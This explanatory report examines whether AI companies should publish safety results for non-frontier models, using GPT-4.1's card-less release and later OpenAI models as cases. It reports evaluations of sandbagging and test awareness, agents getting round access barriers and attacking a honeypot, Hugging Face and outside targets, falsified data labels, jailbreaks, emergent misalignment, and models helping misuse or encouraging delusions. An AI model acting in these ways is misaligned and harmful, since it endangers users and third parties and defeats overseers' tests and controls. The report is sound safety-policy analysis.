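# Should AI companies have to publish safety test results for models they do not call frontier?

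## System cards, safety evaluations and the meanings of "frontier"

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing the model's intended uses, the safety tests the developer ran and their results. Some developers use the older name, model card. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online catalogue, lists 28 recent examples from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Companies usually publish a card with their most capable models. For a cheaper version or an update, the developer may publish a full card, a supplement to an earlier one, or nothing. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. Whether companies should have to publish in such cases is hard to discuss without knowing what the tests measure and what people mean by "frontier".

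### From two pages to 28,000 words

The idea came from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by researchers mostly at Google. It proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany every released model, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The researchers were worried that models make more errors for some groups than for others. Commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned women, and users found out only after companies had deployed the systems. The researchers therefore wanted developers to break results down by sex, age, skin type and combinations of these.

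One of Mitchell and colleagues' two worked examples was a program that scores comments for toxicity. Its first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better. They concluded from this that a developer should update the model card with each new release. They meant the format to fit any trained machine-learning model, and set no minimum size or ability. They also conceded that a card is only as accurate as its author is honest, which remains a weakness. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

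Cards have since grown longer. According to Free Systems, the one for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is 28,000 words long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short passage on training data, followed by long sections on harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, health advice, factual errors and alignment (whether the model does what its developer and users intend). It then covers monitorability, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, and assesses dangerous capabilities. It also describes safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and access controls, which is why "system card" is a better name than "model card".

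In the month after publishing the document, OpenAI corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, added caveats to the alignment section, and appended material on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The company has documented other models in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, from a flagship to the company's fastest and cheapest. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a card for an image classifier. A duty to publish would have to specify how much a developer must disclose, because a "card" can contain almost any amount of information.

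### What the tests measure

Refusal and content tests measure how a model responds to requests it should decline or handle with care. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used difficult conversations modelled on real traffic, on subjects such as self-harm and violence, and measured the share of responses that its policies allow. It ran these tests without the public product's filters, and also checked whether the model refused harmless requests. In jailbreak tests, an attacker, often another AI model, tries to persuade the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In one version, the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds harmful help every time.

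That scoring rule matters a good deal. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a model would resist a single attempt 99% of the time but would resist all of a hundred attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A published refusal rate means little unless the developer also discloses how many attempts the attacker had.

Tests of dangerous capability measure how much harm a model could do or assist without safeguards, so a higher score means greater danger. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, and sets High and Critical capability thresholds. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding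 each step.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, two months later. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups evaluations by the threshold they inform. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that one of these evaluations tested whether the models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. An attempt succeeded if the model got the target computer to run code of the attacker's choosing. Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for the September flagship.

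A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because a model may underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that some biology scores had fallen slightly and raised sandbagging as a concern. He offered no direct evidence of it, but OpenAI reported in the card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, which gives some grounds for caution.

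Some safety tests measure whether a model deceives users or exceeds its authorised limits when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. OpenAI gave models a task that needed a search tool, disabled the tool, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention the problem. In a second test, models met a barrier, such as an access-denied error, partway through office work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the July flagship, looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. A third test followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers set very hard hacking problems and planted a vulnerable service nearby that the model had no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

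OpenAI warned against reading too much into that zero, and outside testing supported the warning by finding behaviour that the company's own honeypot had not. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. The model could not reach any real systems. UK AISI added that the model often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be fake, which would weaken the result if it attacked only for that reason.

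Outside testers depend on the access they get. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning at high volume on two of them. In one exercise, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. In the summary that OpenAI published, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence either way, because the trial was so short and the model so often expressed this awareness.

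### Compute, post-training and distillation

Laws that single out frontier models mostly do so by training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns. Engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a language model of standard design, a rule of thumb gives the total as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words, or pieces of words, in its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The product is roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, gives in its list of large models from June 2025. A few entries show the scale.

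| Model | Estimated training compute, in operations | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | No figure; thought to exceed 10²⁵ | Speculative |

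Grok-3 took about 22 times as much computation as GPT-4. Many of these figures are rough because, when a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for one Chinese model, DeepSeek-v2, was more than four times too high. Epoch placed 33 models above 10²⁵ operations and named another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a compute-based law covers a particular model.

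Compute is a fair guide to ability across the field but a poorer guide to any single model, partly because of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the first large training run. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever produced the better-scoring attempts. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason at length before answering, and it built GPT-6 Astra's protections for users under 18 into post-training. Post-training can change both what a model can do and how it behaves, sometimes with a small fraction of the original computation. Epoch AI does not list fine-tuned variants separately, so two releases that behave quite differently can share an entry.

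Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to give it similar abilities at lower cost. A company may distil its own flagship model to make a cheaper product. Competitors may also do this without permission, and OpenAI tightened its defences against that with GPT-6.2, according to Mowshowitz. A count of the operations used to train the smaller model leaves out the computation used to train the larger one, and so understates what the smaller model may be able to do.

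### Three senses of "frontier"

In everyday use, a frontier model is one of the most capable in the world, so a model stops being frontier as better ones appear. Epoch AI uses a measurable proxy for its database, counting a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out.

"Frontier" can also mean a model covered by a company's own safety framework, which the company writes and whose scope it decides. Marketing language is a poor guide to which models are covered. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as "our new frontier model" and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. Yet OpenAI assessed both under its framework, and both reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology. Only Astra reached the High threshold in self-improvement. Sol also did far better on the Chrome test than OpenAI's flagship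 from ten weeks earlier.

Laws usually define a "frontier" model as one trained with more than a certain amount of computation. California sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union sets it at 10²⁵, but calls these models "systemic risk" models.

Suppose a company trains a model named Tern with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, using well-chosen data, extensive reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and no outputs from larger models. On release, Tern ranks fourth in the world at finding flaws in software. Its ability makes it a frontier model, at least in that field, but it falls below the Californian and European thresholds and outside Epoch AI's top five by compute. Tern gets a full evaluation if the company's own framework covers every public release, but none if the framework covers only models larger than the previous flagship. If a wasteful training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations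 produced a mediocre model, the law's duties would apply to it even though few people would call it frontier.

### Publishing, testing and verifying

The question is whether the law should require a company to disclose safety test results for models that it releases to the public but does not class as frontier. Some of these models, like Tern, may be among the most capable in the world, and some may exceed a legal threshold whatever the company calls them.

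A legal requirement could take three forms. A duty to publish would require a company to disclose the test results it already has. A company that had run no tests could comply by publishing a sentence saying so, which would at least be informative. A duty to test would require a company to run specified evaluations, perhaps a cyberattack test before release, but the results could go to a regulator instead of being published. A duty to verify would require a company to let outsiders check its tests or its claims.

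Verification covers third-party evaluations and audits. In a third-party evaluation, an independent body tests the model, as UK AISI and Apollo Research did. In an audit, an independent body checks whether the company did what its framework or the law requires. A company could pass an audit by running every test it had promised, even if those tests were poor.

Each duty can apply to a different range of models. Writing up existing results takes relatively little work, so a legislature might require it for every public release. Biology and cyber evaluations take specialist work, so it might require them only for models that could plausibly reach a dangerous threshold. Outside testing needs access that companies guard closely, sometimes to an unreleased model and its private reasoning, so it might be required for fewer models still. Someone who thinks it absurd to require a bioweapons evaluation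 of every small chatbot can still believe that a developer who runs one should publish the result.

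## GPT-4.1, released in April 2025 without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, along with two smaller versions, mini and nano. At first only developers could use them, through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, advertised large gains in programming and in following instructions. OpenAI said these gains made the models considerably better at powering agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The models could also take in up to a million tokens at once, about eight times as many as GPT-4o, the general-purpose model OpenAI mainly compared them with.

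OpenAI published dozens of benchmark scores that day but no safety results. The score that drew the most attention was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model must fix a fault in an existing software project. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of them, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also listed scores for GPT-4.5, its large model from earlier that year, and for o1 and o3-mini, which it had trained to reason at length before answering.

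| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |

The 54.6% score excludes 23 problems that OpenAI could not run on its own systems. If those count as failures, the score falls to 52.1%, still the best in the row. GPT-4.1 was well behind the reasoning models in mathematics and science. But OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many key capabilities at much lower cost.

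### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI had still not published a system card by the next day. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo, who said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. Amdo did not say which sense of "frontier" she meant. Epoch AI thought, without much confidence, that the model's training had exceeded 10²⁵ operations, and by OpenAI's own figures the model was better at programming than the older models in the table.

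Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency and for describing a company's safety testing, but that they were voluntary, so companies could decide whether and when to publish them. OpenAI had praised system cards to governments before two international summits, and it had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required many developers to publish safety evaluations. Adler was in open dispute with OpenAI at the time. A week earlier, he and 11 other former employees had filed a proposed court brief arguing that a for-profit OpenAI might cut corners on safety.

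Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the policy group Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's performance gains made a safety report more necessary, because a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk. Much of the disagreement arose because he compared GPT-4.1 with the model customers were already using, while OpenAI compared it with the best models available.

OpenAI gave a fuller defence later in April. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's Preparedness Framework, which concentrates on releases with a plausible chance of reaching a new capability threshold. On this view, a full report on GPT-4.1 would have spent effort on a model unlikely to cause severe harm. However, the spokesperson cited the new version of the framework, and the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o3, a reasoning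 model released on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, as the first launch under that version.

### The ChatGPT release and the Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, making it available to many more people. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reported that Plus, Pro and Team subscribers could select it, with business and university customers to follow within weeks. GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for everyone, including free users.

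Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered the critics in a thread on X, which Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* quoted. He wrote that GPT-4.1 built on the safety work done for GPT-4o and performed "at parity with GPT-4o" across the company's standard safety evaluations. He called the model a notable improvement, but said it added no new modalities (types of input or output, such as speech or images), gave people no new way to interact with it, and did not "surpass o3 in intelligence". Heidecke's case is stronger than Amdo's because he said that OpenAI had tested the model and how it had performed, though he gave no scores in the quoted posts.

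On the same day, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that shows how its models score on some of its safety tests. Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that the company meant to share results on an ongoing basis and update the page with major model updates. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) lists four groups of tests: disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations (factual errors) and instruction hierarchy (whether a model obeys the right party when instructions conflict).

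For example, a developer might tell a tutoring program never to give away answers, and a pupil might then tell it to give one. The model should follow the developer's instruction. eWeek reported that scores on conflicts between developers and users ranged from 0.15 to 0.77, so the hub did include some poor results.

A system card covers more than the hub does. The o3 card reports on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and their review by OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. None of the hub's four groups of tests measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A card is also dated and tied to a release, whereas OpenAI revises the hub over time. The hub came out a month after developers had begun building on GPT-4.1.

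### What outsiders found

The earliest detailed results from outside testers came eight days after the launch, in *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) by SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. Its staff wrote instructions for an imaginary financial adviser, strengthened them with the firm's own tool, and planted a fake administrator login and payment token for attackers to extract. They then ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in 11 categories that ranged from serious ones, such as phishing and data theft, to fairly mild ones, such as profanity and wandering off topic.

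With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as many tests as GPT-4o, though elsewhere in the same report SplxAI put it at three times as many. When SplxAI's staff edited the instructions to follow OpenAI's new prompting advice, GPT-4.1 failed three times as many. Instructions written from scratch for the new model worked much better, but Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, told CyberScoop that his team had needed four to five hours to get them right. He thought that less technical companies would carry over their old instructions.

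The likely cause is that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, so developers have to spell out prohibitions that GPT-4o inferred. OpenAI's launch announcement did say that the model could be more literal and that developers should be explicit, so SplxAI was a little unfair to complain that it did not mention any need to change instructions. But the announcement did not present this as a security matter, which is what a bank would have needed to know.

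SplxAI's figures deserve some caution because the firm tested a single chatbot, kept its full list of attacks secret, and sells a remedy for the weakness it found. GPT-5, which came with a system card, later scored 55 overall on the firm's tests with strengthened instructions, against 97 for GPT-4o. A poor result therefore shows that a change of model can break a customer's defences, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI had skimped on GPT-4.1 in particular.

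In February 2025, a group led by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans described "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. The group repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1 soon after its release, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the peer-reviewed account. The training data for the main experiment was 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and GPT-4o scored each answer for harm.

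The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 about 50%. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the training examples had asked for flaws, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind the code.

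Later work suggests that GPT-4.1 is an extreme case of a common effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the same training on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large models from the Chinese Qwen family, with secure-code versions for comparison. Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code. OpenAI also produced the effect in o3-mini by rewarding wrong information or vulnerable code.

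People rarely train a model on thousands of sabotaged programs by accident. One study that Betley and colleagues discuss found the effect only when at least three-quarters of the examples were insecure, and Betley and colleagues concede that their questions may not predict harm in practice. But OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 through the API, and companies commonly fine-tune models for narrow jobs. A customer whose training data was bad, or sabotaged by a supplier, would have faced more risk with GPT-4.1 than with GPT-4o.

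The broadest outside test of GPT-4.1 came from Anthropic, a competitor. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half, which covered GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and two of Anthropic's own models. An AI agent played the user in invented situations and tried to draw out bad behaviour. It held roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones for the misuse scores, and a Claude model graded the transcripts.

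GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most permissive when the developer's instructions encouraged compliance. Between them, the models in the study helped with bomb recipes, spyware and plans for attacks on sporting events, usually after a simple, direct request. In one case, GPT-4.1 drew up a portfolio for a 68-year-old widow who was worried about volatility. It put 55% in equities, including cryptocurrency and triple-leveraged funds, and calculated that the adviser's fees would roughly triple.

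GPT-4.1, like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also stood out for encouraging delusions. It usually began by advising the simulated user to seek help, but after a few turns it started encouraging the delusion. One such user had stopped taking an antipsychotic drug and believed that unmedicated brains could put out streetlights. GPT-4.1 replied that it was honoured to witness the user's moment of discovery.

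Bowman and colleagues cautioned that the two companies had relaxed some external safety filters for the exercise, so ChatGPT itself might have blocked many of these answers, and that the absolute scores depend on which scenarios the team picked. They found no model "egregiously misaligned", and Claude Opus 4 shared many of the same faults to a lesser degree. Still, OpenAI acknowledged room for improvement and said that GPT-5 did significantly better on misuse.

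### Does "less capable than o3" mean "no new risk"?

OpenAI's argument is a good one for some dangers. If a company has tested its strongest model and found that it gives a would-be bioterrorist little useful help, a model that knows less and reasons less well will probably give even less. The company would learn almost nothing from a second round of expensive biology tests. None of the outside tests suggests that GPT-4.1 had reached a dangerous level of ability that o3 had not.

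The argument assumes that models can be ranked on a single scale of ability, but OpenAI's own launch table shows otherwise. GPT-4.1 beat o3-mini at repairing software but scored barely more than half as much in mathematics. If the worry is hacking, GPT-4.1 has to be compared with o3 on hacking, because "intelligence" is too vague. Outsiders also could not check the comparison on launch day, because o3 was not yet out.

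The argument fails for behaviour. How readily a model refuses harmful requests or goes along with a user's delusions depends heavily on post-training, and a less capable model may well do worse. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's results, in which o3 was more cautious on misuse than GPT-4.1, despite being more capable, and GPT-4.1 was among the worst. Someone who read o3's system card and assumed that GPT-4.1 was safer because it was weaker would have been wrong.

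Heidecke's claim of parity with GPT-4o is harder to dismiss. Bowman and colleagues found the two models similarly permissive on misuse, which fits what he said. The differences outsiders found came from other tests, which involved long conversations with a deluded user, old instructions carried over to a new model, and fine-tuning on bad code. GPT-4.1 could therefore match GPT-4o on every standard evaluation and still behave in ways that a customer who switched didn't expect.

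### What a duty to publish would have added

Since OpenAI says it had already run its standard evaluations, a duty to publish would have required little extra work. Customers would have had the scores behind the "parity" claim in April, before they moved their products to GPT-4.1. OpenAI would also have had to disclose whether it had run any biology or hacking tests on the model or had relied on the comparison with stronger models, and either answer would have been more useful than "not a frontier model".

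A requirement only to publish test results would have left out most of what outsiders later found, unless OpenAI had privately found it too. A requirement to test might have covered sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, for which OpenAI first published evaluations with GPT-5. It is very unlikely to have covered the effects of fine-tuning on insecure code, which Evans's group had first described only two months before the launch. Outside researchers are better placed to find problems that nobody has thought to list, and the API gave them enough access to do so without a legal right to it. But they could start only once the model was on sale, and Anthropic published its findings more than four months after the launch.

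OpenAI has since documented smaller models more fully. The GPT-5 system card covers the mini versions as well as the main ones. OpenAI's October 2026 addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra has sections on jailbreaks, simulated mental-health conversations and deceiving users.

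## How companies decide which models get a full evaluation

No law required OpenAI to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so critics could only hold the company to its promises. Like its main competitors, OpenAI had signed pledges to governments and written its own safety framework. Each of these promises applies only to certain models, so a company can keep them all and still release a capable model with no report.

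### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. According to the preamble, companies had a duty to test every model for biological, cyber and societal risks and to publish the results. Under the more specific sixth commitment, companies would publish a report on every significant new public release "within scope", covering the safety evaluations they had run, the model's main limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

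A short clause above the list limited the commitments that mention particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reprints the text, and OpenAI posted the same wording on its own website. That month, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out that the commitments left out any system that merely equalled GPT-4, and apparently specialised systems as well (CNAS, 2023).

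The word "overall" excludes a model that beats all its rivals at programming but trails them at most other tasks. "Current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the clause covers many of the cheap models on sale in 2026, because they outperform GPT-4. If it means the date of each release, the clause covers only record-breaking models, and a company that has fallen behind the leaders never has to report.

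A second round of commitments, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023), instead compares a new model with the same company's best model and covers it if it is more powerful overall. Suppose the industry's best model scores 80 on some overall measure, and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company releases a model that scores 70, the September wording requires a report but the July wording does not. For the company with the industry's best model, the two tests are the same, and both exempt any weaker model it releases.

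Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed further commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. More joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework. These promises cover only "frontier AI", which the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

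"Match or exceed" covers more than the White House wording because it includes companies whose models only equal the leader's. It still excludes a model deliberately built to be cheaper and slightly less capable. The signatories may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, though they said they would still share more with governments.

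The Seoul pledge led companies to publish safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one, including all five discussed here. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reported that six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one.

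### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April, the day after the company released GPT-4.1. It applies to a new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risk. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that describes how a model could cause severe harm and how well the company's protections would prevent it.

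OpenAI gives four examples of what the rule covers. The first is every frontier model it plans to release, such as o1 or o3. The second is an agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. The third is a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change makes the earlier reports out of date. The fourth is incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

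That last example is hard to apply in practice, because OpenAI has to measure a model's abilities to some extent before it can know whether they have jumped. Read strictly, the word "unexpectedly" also excludes a large improvement that the engineers had planned, although the general rule about plausible chances should cover the dangerous cases. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides.

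A footnote states that if OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has found to be below the High threshold, the result will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. This was reasonable in April 2025, when OpenAI believed that none of its models could yet pose a severe risk. The footnote does not cover a model distilled from GPT-6 Astra, because Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity. But OpenAI could still exempt such a model under the general rule by concluding that Astra's Safeguards Report already addressed the same risks.

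A covered model first goes through what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests. Each has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI tries to find the most that an attacker could get out of the model, so it uses the highest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It may conclude that the model is below the threshold, that the model has crossed it, or that the company needs a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

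OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", a term its framework does not define. For these, it will disclose what it tested, the results in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks they are necessary. When it announced the framework, OpenAI instead promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had done for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

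That list is hard to reconcile with the company's defence of GPT-4.1. o3-mini was a small, cheap model, and Operator and deep research were agent products. If all three counted as frontier releases, "frontier" did not simply mean the largest or most capable model. OpenAI may have counted o3-mini as frontier because it could reason at length, which GPT-4.1 could not, but customers could not learn that from the announcement.

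OpenAI does not promise to run Preparedness tests or publish results for a model outside the framework, though it may well run other safety tests, as it did with GPT-4.1. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Encouraging users' delusions, however badly, could therefore never bring a model under the framework.

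OpenAI can also change which dangers its framework covers. In April 2025, it removed persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would rely instead on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning, and on monitoring after release. Since then, a large increase in a model's ability to manipulate people has not been enough by itself to bring the model under the framework.

### The promised rewrite, and a second framework

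On 18 August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way. No replacement seems to have followed by mid-November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the September announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, still linked to the framework's April 2025 update. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists no new version among its items from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

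The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded to the danger by pausing some training for two weeks and tightening security. But the company moved faster on its internal safeguards than on the public rules outsiders could use to judge it.

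One of the August measures uses a better trigger than the label "frontier". OpenAI now requires its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". This covers a cheaper model that reaches the level of Sol, the line below Astra, even if no one calls it a flagship. The rule concerns monitoring inside the company and does not require OpenAI to publish anything, but it shows that OpenAI can define a rule's scope by capability.

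OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations. It applies to models that count as frontier under California's law or as posing systemic risk under the European Union's, so the compute thresholds in those laws determine which models it covers. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach, does not depend on compute thresholds.

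OpenAI writes a Model Report for each model in scope and, at launch, publishes details of its assessments in a system card or elsewhere. It considers a wider range of dangers than in the older framework, including harmful manipulation, though it calls its work on that exploratory. It also counts any risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

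Updates get less attention. For models subject to the European law, OpenAI will revise a Model Report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because further post-training has changed what the model can do. It will also consider revising the reports on its most capable models every six months. It can decline to revise a report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. When it releases an updated model, it "may" run a lighter set of tests to find out whether more testing is needed, but it does not promise to publish the results.

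### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Anthropic set the clearest numerical trigger in any of these policies. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the company gave each new model a preliminary assessment, then a comprehensive one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Outsiders could dispute how Anthropic measured effective compute, but the threshold was a specific number. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with version 3, which it built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

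The most detailed comparison of the frameworks predates that change. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the criterion to the highest standard. Firm commitments score better than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

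| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

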